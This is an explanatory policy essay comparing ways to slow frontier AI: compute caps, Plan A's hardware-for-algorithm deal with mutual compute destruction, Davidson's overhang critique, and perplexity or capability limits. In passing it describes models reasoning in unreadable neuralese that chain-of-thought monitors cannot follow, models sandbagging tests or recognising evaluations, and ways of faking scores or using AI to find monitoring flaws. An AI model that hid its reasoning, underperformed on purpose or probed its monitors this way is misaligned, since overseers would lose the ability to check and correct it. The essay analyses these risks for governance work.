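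An exemption for safety work brings back the problem of telling it apart from capability work. A company could have its newest model debug the training code for a safety experiment, then use the same code in its next product. The AI Futures Project would like exemptions for testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop them if companies exploited them. It also suggests allowing AI-assisted safety research only on the compute covered by its publication rule.

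The rule also has to define when a model finished training. If a company fine-tunes a nine-month-old model on the outputs of its newest one, the older model may gain some of the newer one's abilities. Restarting the nine-month wait after every change would prevent this, but a company would then have to wait even after fixing a minor fault.

Anthropic's own rule has no such mechanism. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that the company alone decides where safety work ends and capability work begins. Evaluators inside the company could in principle check this, but only with enough access to see how staff use each model.

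Häggström also criticises Amodei for recommending 60 to 90 days while applying only 14. He thinks a company that might destroy the world should take every chance to delay, whatever its competitors do. Anthropic's reluctance is easier to understand if waiting means losing the lead. But a 14-day rule at one company doesn't slow its rivals, so only the legal version would do much to keep a compute cap effective for longer.

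The legal version also has critics. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure and says established companies would end up writing the rules, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). An agency that could extend the wait indefinitely would have great power over a company's research. Congress could cap the wait and let companies appeal to a court, but a short cap would leave the agency unable to respond if AI research began to accelerate.

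## Limiting hardware or limiting algorithms

A compute cap with open research limits hardware and leaves algorithmic research unrestricted. In July 2026, AI Futures Project recommended nearly the opposite in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China let hardware grow and restrict progress in algorithms. Some critics of the plan want a similar slowdown but would limit hardware instead.

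### How Plan A would work

AI Futures Project calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, a deal between the US and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author helped write the scenario, says China might agree because it has many of the same fears as the United States and, since it is losing the race, would benefit from an enforced tie.

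The two countries would take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones and move them into data centres that both can audit. Companies would then train much bigger models there. Forethought reports that training runs in the scenario grow from 10^26 FLOP now to 10^32 in 2035. In the mid-2030s the companies would stop at systems about as capable as the best human experts, and those systems would spend years on alignment research inside secure data centres. A joint body called the Consortium would decide which new algorithms are too dangerous to use.

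The group expects any such deal to break down eventually, so its plan tries to get as much alignment work as possible out of the years the deal lasts, rather than simply stopping. Astral Codex Ten points to New START as a precedent. That American–Russian nuclear treaty was suspended in 2023 over Ukraine and expired in 2026. Stopping could also let a covert project catch up. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of the plan, add that it aims to keep the whole process reversible.

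### Why AI Futures Project would let hardware grow

A developer can make a model more capable by making it bigger or by finding a better method, and the plan treats the first as safer. Today's reasoning models write out their working in ordinary words before they answer. A person or another AI system can read this "chain of thought" and may notice if the model is planning something it shouldn't. A developer with few chips might get more from them by letting the model reason in long lists of numbers, called neuralese, which nobody can read, while one with plenty of chips could get the same capability from a huge model that still reasons in words.

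Making models larger wouldn't by itself keep their reasoning readable. A very large model might do more of its thinking without writing it down, and governments would still have to ban companies from using neuralese. More chips would make that ban easier to accept, because companies would give up less by obeying it.

Algorithms also leak to covert projects more easily than chips do, and AI Futures Project gives this as one of its main reasons for relying on compute. The covert Chinese project in its scenario has about 0.25% of the world's AI chips. If the legal stock grows 100-fold and the project's stock stays the same, the project's share falls to 0.0025%. Under a hardware freeze, its share would stay at 0.25%, and it could use any new algorithm that reached it.

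The group sees it as an advantage that its transparency rules may discourage companies from funding algorithmic research. It still expects some algorithmic progress, because it thinks solving alignment would inevitably produce some. But a team member has since conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation rather than transparency.

### Whether regulators could hold algorithms back

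Critics doubt that regulators could manage this. One commenter in AI Futures Project's online discussion of the plan imagines an Indian company that publishes a vague paper about a method for making its AI smoother to use. India's regulator, which is known for leniency, has approved the method. Academics tell the American agency that the model seems smarter, though the standard benchmarks don't show it. The agency has only 200 staff and receives complaints from everywhere. By the time it raises the matter with India, European and American companies have copied the method. A month later, tests suggest that the method may be making models more inclined to scheme against their users, and the President would have to threaten other leaders to get the method withdrawn.

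The commenter guesses that rules of this kind couldn't slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two, and that the countries most willing to bend them would gain an advantage. He trusts governments much more to control chips and chip factories, which are physical objects. The story shows how hard it would be to prove that a particular idea had violated the deal. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes the related complaint that the plan explains in detail how the two countries would watch and destroy each other's compute, but lacks procedures for making decisions.

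If hardware kept growing, the regulators' job would become even harder. Forethought doubts that anyone could keep researchers from finding scale-dependent innovations, since big training runs make them easier to recognise. Larger runs would also make it worth finding new methods that are useless in smaller ones. If the gain from such a method grew with compute (C) as the Transformer's did, roughly as C^0.28, the gain would be almost 50 times as large at 10^32 FLOP as at 10^26.

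### The compute overhang

Tom Davidson set out the best-known objection to the plan in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. He worries about the compute overhang, the chips that the deal stops people from using to speed up AI research but that somebody could quickly switch to that use if the deal failed. He compares the plan to a city that holds off a fire while filling its streets with dry wood.

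His estimate starts from the plan's own figures. The world's stock of compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year from 2030 to 2033 and by 0.1 to 0.3 a year from 2034 to 2040. Three years at 0.7 come to 2.1 orders of magnitude, or roughly 100-fold by the start of 2033. One more year at 0.7 and six at 0.2 add 1.9, which is roughly another 100-fold by 2040. Davidson reports AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed, the explosion would therefore be faster than in 2030 by a factor of

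5^2 = 25 in 2033

5^4 = 625 in 2040

An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040.

These results depend heavily on the fivefold figure. Ten times the compute would run ten times as many AI researchers and experiments. R in the research equation would rise tenfold, so a fivefold speed-up corresponds to λ of about 0.7. Chan and colleagues calculated an average λ of 1.40 from past data, which would make the speed-up 25-fold. But some work takes a fixed amount of time however many chips there are, because researchers must see the result of one experiment before designing the next. That could make the real figure much lower. The table shows what would happen to a year-long explosion.

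| Speed-up for each tenfold increase in compute | Length in 2033 | Length in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 months | 23 days |
| 3 | 6 weeks | 4.5 days |
| 5 | 2 weeks | 14 hours |

The explosion would be much faster in every row. The figure of 14 hours for a year's research is hard to believe, but Davidson's argument doesn't depend on it. Even if AI systems took a few weeks, governments would have very little time to respond.

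He adds that the plan would also build up an overhang of methods. Companies would publish algorithms that the Consortium then banned, and anyone who broke the deal could adopt all of them at once. More companies and countries would also acquire enough chips to start an explosion of their own. Each would have reason to fear that another might start one first, and that fear could cause the deal to collapse.

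How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without a deal. Davidson says that if an intelligence explosion is 99% likely to kill everyone, speeding it up 100 times can't make things much worse. But if the risk of extinction was 10%, and a shortage of compute would have prevented the explosion, the extra chips could greatly increase the danger.

A compute cap can also produce an overhang. If a law limits training runs but not chip production, companies will keep buying chips for inference and smaller experiments. If the world's stock kept growing at its recent rate of 3.3-fold a year, it would be about 390 times as large after five years, and by the fivefold rule an explosion would run about 65 times as fast. Some of the methods researchers found under the cap would also work far better in the first large runs after it ended. To avoid the overhang, governments have to limit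 the chips themselves.

### Mutual destruction of compute

Plan A would address the overhang through mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within reach of Chinese weapons, and its chips would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep working. China would put its own data centres in Canada on the same terms. If either country caught the other cheating, it could destroy the other's data centres and stop sending the messages.

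The idea resembles an earlier proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which rival powers would threaten sabotage to deter each other from seeking AI dominance. One of its authors complained that the plan hadn't cited it, and AI Futures Project apologised and promised to do so. Another commenter objected that Mongolia has only about 2 gigawatts of grid capacity, a figure from a chatbot. AI Futures Project replied that computing on this scale would need new power stations anyway, and these could just as well be built in Mongolia.

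Davidson first doubts that either side could detect a violation in time. If detection takes several days, the explosion may already be over, or the cheating country may have copied its model weights and methods to a safe place. That country could also use millions of expert-level AI systems to look for flaws in the monitoring. He suggests that every country make its AI systems refuse such work, though he admits that people trying to strengthen the monitoring also need to study its flaws.

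Destroying the chips quickly might also be difficult. A country that intended to cheat could secretly disable the shutdown mechanism, disrupt its rival's forces and fly in troops to defend its data centres. To make this harder, the plan could forbid countries to keep soldiers near their data centres. A third power would make the plan harder to enforce. If Europe caught up and placed some data centres within reach of the United States and others within reach of China, neither country could destroy all of them alone. China and Europe could then start an intelligence explosion together that the United States couldn't stop.

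Davidson's greatest doubt is whether a government would order an attack on a cheating rival's data centres. Fear of retaliation discourages a nuclear first strike, but here it would also discourage punishing a cheater. If the United States cheated, China would know that destroying American data centres meant losing its own, so it would have a strong reason to leave them alone and race.

Destruction wouldn't even improve China's position in that race. In the plan's version of 2040, the United States has 35% of the world's compute and China has 20%. Each country also keeps some chips in storage that the other can't easily destroy. The United States holds 80% of those chips and China holds 8%. If both carried out their threats, China would go from having more than half as much compute as the United States to having a tenth as much.

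Each side would have to destroy chip factories and AI-controlled robots as well as data centres, because the factories could soon replace the lost chips and the robots could build more factories. By then, the factories and robots would make up most of the physical economy. Davidson recalls that Nvidia successfully lobbied the American government to loosen export controls on its chips, and expects far greater pressure against an order like this one.

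He suggests taking the decision away from people by programming very reliable AI systems to bomb data centres when they detect a violation. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then start a war.

The threat is most credible at the beginning, when an explosion would still take months and the two countries would lose less by carrying out the threat. It becomes less credible as the number of chips grows, which is when the plan relies on it most.

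### Freezing hardware and advancing through software

Davidson's alternative is to ban building more compute and chip factories, and let capabilities rise slowly through better software. Nobody would accumulate a large reserve of chips, so a collapse of the deal would be less dangerous. Governments could also pause more easily, because each would have less reason to fear a sudden move by another.

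He concedes two large drawbacks. Progress through compute is probably safer, since a company limited to today's hardware may turn to smaller models that reason in neuralese. He calls this "a big deal", but argues that researchers will have to learn to align such models eventually, because otherwise the world would have to keep banning a method that anyone could adopt at any time. Under his alternative, researchers would get help with the problem from the safe models they already had, though these would be less capable than the models available under Plan A.

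The other drawback is that methods could leak to covert projects. To reduce this risk, Davidson would have companies guard their methods better, favour methods that are of little use without many chips, and design software and hardware together so that the software runs badly on other hardware. AI Futures Project, on the other side of the debate, also wants companies to favour methods that don't spread easily.

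Davidson's alternative limits hardware, as a compute cap does, but it also depends on companies keeping their methods secret rather than publishing them, which fits poorly with a policy of open research.

Although he isn't sure which approach is safer, Davidson would let software advance first because that keeps more options open. Governments will learn over time whether they can verify a deal quickly, eliminate covert projects and keep important methods secret. If they freeze hardware first and find that they can't trust neuralese models, they can build more chips and scale up. If they let hardware grow first and find that they can't detect violations fast enough, they would have to destroy enormously valuable data centres and factories, which people would be very reluctant to do.

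The argument is strong on hardware, but it omits the important fact that governments can't make people forget a method, even though they can destroy chips if they accept the loss. Improvements made during the software phase would remain when hardware started growing again. If algorithms had become 100 times as efficient and governments then allowed 100 times as many chips, effective compute would rise 10,000-fold. Governments could still switch, as Davidson says, but they wouldn't have the same choice they had at the start.

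Davidson's other concern about Plan A is that it strengthens China. China nearly catches up in compute, and public research lets it catch up in algorithms. If the deal then failed, China would have a much better chance of winning the race, and he fears this would lead to a single global dictator. He still thinks the plan reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it raises the risk of such a dictatorship. A hardware freeze would preserve America's lead in chips, which makes the freeze more attractive to Washington and less attractive to Beijing.

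### Plan A*

A third arrangement, "Plan A*", appears in AI Futures Project's discussion thread. Its proposer appears to work at Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, and to have spent months on the scenario. Plan A* keeps much of Plan A but lets algorithmic progress continue, relying on heavy restrictions on compute supply to slow it down. The proposer thinks that in many possible futures this would gain 15 to 30 years on its own.

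The comment gives no calculation for that figure, but the research equation allows a rough check. Suppose research input stops growing and efficiency starts out improving threefold a year. With λ = β = 1, algorithms would improve about 17-fold in 15 years and 34-fold in 30. With λ = β = 0.5, they would improve about 85-fold and 305-fold. At today's pace, those gains would take 2.6 to 5.2 years. The estimate is therefore plausible if superintelligence is about three to five years of ordinary algorithmic progress away and people keep doing most of the research.

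The delay could be longer, because better algorithms would also have to make up for the progress that more chips would have supplied without a limit. It could also be far shorter if AI systems took over the research. In Davidson's earlier example, unlimited AI labour raised the pace about 30-fold even with experiments as a bottleneck, which would cut 15 to 30 years to between six and twelve months. The real effect should be smaller, because scarce hardware would limit how many AI researchers could run, and its size would depend on how many chips governments left in use.

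In a reply in the thread, someone apparently from the team counts Plan A* among about five plans competitive with Plan A. AI Futures Project has also said that a version that relies mainly on limiting compute would answer Davidson's concern about the overhang and be easier to enforce than its own plan. It would like someone to work out that version in as much detail as Plan A.

Another commenter would also dismantle the supply chain for advanced chips, including the factories and their equipment. He estimates that countries would then need 10 to 20 years to rebuild it and train leading AI systems again, which would give them time to revive a failed deal. The team thinks this might be as good as Plan A or better. Its main worry is a covert project with 100,000 chips, which would have little influence among today's many data centres but might be very powerful if they were gone. If such a project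 improved its algorithms 10- or 100-fold over a decade, it might come within a few years of automating AI research while everyone else was still negotiating.

### Which assumption each plan depends on

| | Plan A | Davidson's alternative | Plan A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Grows about 10,000-fold from 2030 to 2040 | Stops growing | Stays scarce |
| Algorithms | Regulators restrict them | Companies improve them slowly | Research continues, with few chips |
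| Leakage | Small if the restrictions work | Large unless companies keep methods secret | Large if they publish |
| Overhang if the deal fails | Very large | Small | Small |
| Reversibility | Governments must destroy chips to go back | They can add chips but can't withdraw methods | They can add chips but can't withdraw methods |
| Enforceability | Inspectors must judge ideas as well as watch chips | Inspectors watch chips and the pace of software | Inspectors mainly watch chips |
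| Alignment | Large models can keep reasoning in words | Companies may turn to neuralese sooner | Companies may turn to neuralese sooner |
| Main assumption | The deal lasts, or the threat of destruction is real | Covert projects don't get the new methods | Scarce chips keep research slow, even with AI systems doing it |

Plan A looks best to someone who trusts the two governments to keep their deal and fears a hidden project, while the case for limiting hardware is stronger for someone who expects the deal to fail. Past treaties give more reason to expect failure, and Plan A is itself based on the assumption that the deal won't last indefinitely. Limiting chips would also spare regulators from having to decide which ideas are dangerous before anyone has used them at full scale.

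Plan A* is the closest of the three to a compute cap with open research, but leakage would affect Plan A* and such a cap differently. Suppose a covert project has 500,000 H100-equivalents. Under Plan A*, legal developers might still have hundreds of times as many chips and could use a large share of them for training. The covert project would need algorithms to improve by a similar factor before it could match their best models.

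Under MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, the covert project would start far ahead of everyone who obeyed the law. At 50% utilisation, its chips could perform about 8 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, which is 8,000 times the legal maximum for a single run, and it could use every method that law-abiding researchers published. Setting a lower cap on training runs therefore makes governments more dependent on finding hidden chips.

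## Limits on capability instead of compute

A compute cap weakens as algorithms improve because it limits only the compute used to train a model. A capability limit sets a ceiling on what the model can do, as measured by tests, regardless of the chips or methods the developer used. If a laboratory learns to get three times as much from the same compute, its next model will be closer to that ceiling. In November 2026, leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic both argued for capability limits, though they differed on what to measure and who should decide.

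### Perplexity

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the more specific proposal on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and on what they must achieve before anyone exceeds it. For example, they might have to develop a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's chain of thought. More limits would follow.

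A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. A tester runs the model on text it hasn't trained on and records the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next. For N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Suppose the test text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. Their average, 1.39, is the log-perplexity, and the perplexity is e^1.39, or 4. This means the model's uncertainty was about the same as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower values are better, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0. Developers already track log-perplexity because it is the prediction error they reduce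 during pre-training.

OpenAI measures its models on a fixed snapshot of company code that is kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The table converts the published figures, assuming they use natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
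| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | Useful chain-of-thought reasoning |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further "transformative capabilities", which he can't name |

The last row is a forecast, and it shows how hard it would be to choose a limit. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody could tell beforehand which abilities would appear at which score, and a regulator setting a FLOP cap has the same problem.

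His main worry is that AI systems themselves will soon improve pre-training methods. He thinks an "avalanche" of such advances is conceivable as early as 2027, and doubts that research on alignment and monitoring would keep up. He attributes the steep improvement in OpenAI's scores in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. A perplexity limit would apply equally whether people or AI systems had found the new methods.

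### Why a better algorithm uses up the allowance

Log-perplexity falls along the smooth scaling curve described earlier. In terms of effective compute, A × C, a simple version is

L = L₀ + b × (A × C)^(−α)

L is log-perplexity, and L₀ is the part of it that no model can remove, because text is never completely predictable. The constant b sets the height of the curve, and α sets how fast it falls. Algorithmic efficiency A and compute C appear only as a product, so tripling either one lowers L by the same amount.

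Take L₀ = 1.9 and α = 0.093 from the Transformers that Gundlach's team trained at MIT, and suppose that a base-year run of 10^25 FLOP scores 2.90. One country bans runs above 10^25 FLOP, and another bans models that score below 2.70. Developers in both countries keep using exactly 10^25 FLOP while algorithms improve threefold a year.

| Year | A | Log-perplexity | Under the FLOP cap | Under the perplexity limit |
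|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.90 | Legal | Legal |
| 1 | 3 | 2.80 | Legal | Legal |
| 2 | 9 | 2.72 | Legal | Legal |
| 3 | 27 | 2.64 | Legal | Illegal |

The perplexity limit is equivalent to a ceiling of about 1.1 × 10^26 on A × C. In the third year, developers can comply only by cutting training runs to about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The limit therefore works like a compute cap that falls exactly as fast as the algorithms in use improve.

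A perplexity limit also avoids much of the trouble with lowering a compute cap on a schedule, which would reward companies for hiding their improvements. A secret method still lowers the perplexity of the model trained with it, so hiding the method doesn't get the company a larger allowance. A sudden invention as valuable as the Transformer would show up in the measurement as soon as someone trained a model with it, even if regulators didn't know about it.

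thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes a comment in which a METR employee, speaking for himself, made roughly this point. He wasn't sure that perplexity is exactly the right metric for slowing AI development, but he thought it much better than compute alone, since gains in compute efficiency seem to be a very large part of the acceleration.

Better algorithms would still make the limit cheaper to reach, and cheaper to exceed for anyone who ignored the law.

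### What the score leaves out

Pachocki concedes that perplexity doesn't reflect advances made after pre-training. Letting a model reason step by step greatly increases what it can do but doesn't improve its perplexity score. According to thezvi, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same score on OpenAI's own chart despite being almost three years apart. He attributes this to most of OpenAI's progress in that period coming from post-training and reasoning. A limit based on perplexity alone would have treated the two models as nearly equal. Pre-training has clearly started improving again only since GPT-5.3.

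A FLOP cap has a similar gap if it doesn't limit inference, but it can count reinforcement learning compute. A perplexity limit needs other tests alongside it, which is why Pachocki mentions "other measurements".

He also concedes that laboratories' scores are hard to compare. One reason is that laboratories cut text into tokens differently. In the example above, the model gave the whole three-token text a probability of 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/64. Suppose another company's model gives the text the same probability but cuts it into four tokens. Its log-perplexity is ln(64)/4, or 1.04, and its perplexity is 2.8, compared with 4 for the first model, although it predicted the text no better.

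Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggests reporting bits per byte instead. This divides the total uncertainty by the length of the text in bytes, so the score doesn't depend on how each company splits the text into tokens. A probability of 1/64 corresponds to 6 bits, so if the text is 12 bytes long, both models score 0.5. But a model trained mostly on code would still do better on a test made of code than an equally capable model that wasn't.

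Pachocki also lists as a weakness that nobody knows L₀, the floor on log-perplexity, for the test data. As scores approach this floor, they improve by smaller amounts, even though the models may be improving more. To give a rough idea of how much this matters, the table uses the same scaling curve to show how much effective compute would have to grow to lower log-perplexity from 0.76 to 0.70, for three invented values of L₀.

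| L₀ | Growth in effective compute from 0.76 to 0.70 |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.5-fold |
| 0.5 | 17-fold |
| 0.6 | 160-fold |

The exponent comes from small models trained on ordinary text, so the real numbers for OpenAI's code could be quite different. But a limit of 0.70 might be one generation of models away or several, and a regulator can't tell which from the score alone.

Finally, Pachocki concedes that predicting tokens isn't a task anyone cares about in itself. A low perplexity score doesn't show whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Google DeepMind researchers have also warned that a low score doesn't prove accuracy.

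### Whether outsiders can check the score

Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports the objection that third parties can't verify OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code, a weakness Pachocki doesn't list. The test set is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's chart may be a measurement artefact, though thezvi doubts it.

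Microsoft has already shown a partial remedy. With OpenAI's permission, it ran its MAI-2 Base model on the same test data and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies split text into tokens the same way, so the scores are directly comparable. An independent tester could keep a similar test set secret and run every company's models on it.

The tester would still need to know that it had the company's real model. Under a limit, a company would want its model to look worse than it is, the opposite of its incentive when it publishes scores to impress customers. It could leave out training text that resembles the test, or distort the model's output. If it halved the probability that the model gave to every correct token and spread the rest over nonsense, log-perplexity would rise by ln 2, or 0.69. That is three times the improvement from GPT-3.5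 to the model that solved the mathematics problems. The company could remove the distortion after the test.

An inspector who could see the model's code would catch such a crude trick, but a number alone would not reveal it. Anthropic has published no comparable scores. thezvi wants it to, but thinks American securities law may make that difficult until 14 December because the company has just gone public.

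### Amodei, Altman and Brockman

Amodei's essay of 30 November, which proposes the waiting period described earlier, also outlines a wider law on frontier AI. Diario TI reports that he prefers capability thresholds to compute caps. Under his plan, the government could block the training or deployment of a model that passed a threshold unless safety had improved to match. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and the essay proposes no values for them. Amodei welcomed OpenAI's perplexity metric as a step towards a common measure of capability.

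This preference fits Amodei's argument that the size of the risk depends on how carefully companies train their models, how well they can look inside them, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. A fixed FLOP cap treats careful and careless developers alike. A threshold that a company may pass once its safeguards are good enough gives it a commercial reason to improve them. But someone must be able to tell when safety has improved enough, which is at least as hard as measuring capability.

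Anthropic has tried something similar on itself. It postponed pre-training of its next model from November to January because it decided to require a higher standard of safety for that generation, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei admits that this will make up for part of the delay. If algorithms improve threefold a year, six weeks of research adds about 14% to the training run's effective compute.

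Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published *People must remain in control of the future* a few hours after Amodei's essay appeared. They propose "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". They worry that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Developers would also have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

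Altman and Brockman call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ" and would use it alongside other evaluations. But perplexity doesn't measure how a model compares with a person, so a limit "relative to people" would need a different metric. The first threshold would depend mainly on monitorability, meaning whether people can still follow what a model is doing. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces a post in which Altman calls the proposal a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot.

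Diario TI notes that the statement does not specify a first limit, who would verify compliance, or a penalty for a laboratory that breaks the agreement. The statement relies on standards agreed among companies, whereas Amodei wants a law under which government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models. A law seems more likely to hold, because any one company could gain a lead by leaving a voluntary agreement. But thezvi doubts that mandatory testing would have much effect either, since the major laboratories already test their models before release. He also complains that Anthropic prefers capability tests but has not named a specific one.

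### An index of abilities

The AI Futures Project suggested in August that the government measure capability with a composite index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Unlike perplexity, such an index can reflect gains from post-training and reasoning. The group would prefer a version focused on risky abilities, above all the ability to automate AI research, and would keep some of the benchmarks private so that companies couldn't prepare for them.

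A company might instead train a model to do badly on the tests, which researchers call sandbagging. The group thinks auditors could usually detect this. Auditors could fine-tune the model on AI research tasks and see whether its performance jumped, since a model that already has an ability should need little training to show it. They could also have AI systems search the company's research records for signs that it had trained the model to fail.

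Sandbagging is harder to deal with if a model does it on its own initiative. Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising when someone is testing them, and today's main ways of auditing their alignment to become less effective. If so, a capability limit would be least reliable for the most capable models.

The group's preferred long-term rule would limit risk directly. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe over a coming period, and the law would set a maximum. In the group's example, three companies developing AI under this rule would each run a risk of roughly 1% a month. A company could gain permission to continue by choosing an algorithm that was safer but ten times less efficient. The estimates would be subjective, though, and companies would press the assessors for low ones. The group also warns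 that a government could use the process to punish a company it disliked, which is harder with a compute rule that applies equally to every frontier company.

### What a regulator can know, and when

Inspectors can count compute before training starts and without examining the model. But PYMNTS reports that developers often learn what a new model can do only after they have built it. By then the weights exist, and someone can steal them or keep training them in secret.

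Perplexity falls between the two. Developers track it throughout training and can estimate its final value by extrapolating from smaller runs, so they could stop just short of a limit. But they still wouldn't know which new abilities the model had acquired.

Compute is also easier to measure precisely than capability. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log the chip-hours behind every piece of work. Dean and Larsen consider the basic method too easy to cheat, but argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to deceive the auditors. By comparison, an error of 0.05 in log-perplexity near the limit in the scaling example corresponds to a factor of two in effective compute.

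Measuring training compute precisely is of limited use if compute gradually stops tracking how dangerous a model is. If algorithms become three times more efficient each year, then after three years even an exact FLOP count understates a model's effective compute by a factor of 27 relative to the base year. By then, a perplexity score that was wrong by a factor of two would be a better guide to the danger, provided that most of the progress had come from pre-training.

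### Using both

A policy can use a compute threshold to select models for testing, then use the test results to decide whether to restrict them. The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026) describes a plan of this kind that Amodei published in June. The plan would require outside testing of models above a compute threshold for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block deployment based on the results, but only for those four risks.

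Without a compute threshold, regulators would have to test every small company's models. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 article in the AI publication Transformer, suggested setting the threshold just above the current generation of models, testing every model above it, and raising it if the next generation proved harmless.

Raising the compute threshold makes sense only while the largest models are not yet dangerous. Once a test finds a dangerous ability, the threshold has to start falling, because algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to reproduce that ability. Suppose testers find one in a model trained with 10^27 FLOP. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, developers could produce the same ability with about 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP three years later, and a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would miss it.

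The result would also help set a compute cap. The formula for a cap's lifetime depends on D, the compute required to train a dangerous model, and a failed test gives the first real evidence of D's value. In this example, D is at most 10^27 FLOP with current methods. Regulators could set the cap well below that figure and test new models trained under it every few months. If the models' scores rose faster than expected, regulators would lower the cap without first settling which published estimate of algorithmic progress was right.

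In a law that leaves research open, the compute cap would prevent the largest training runs without anyone having to predict what they would produce, and the capability limit would apply to developers who stayed under the cap but had found much better methods. A covert project would escape both. Testers would never see its model, so a government that preferred capability limits would still have to find and track the hardware.
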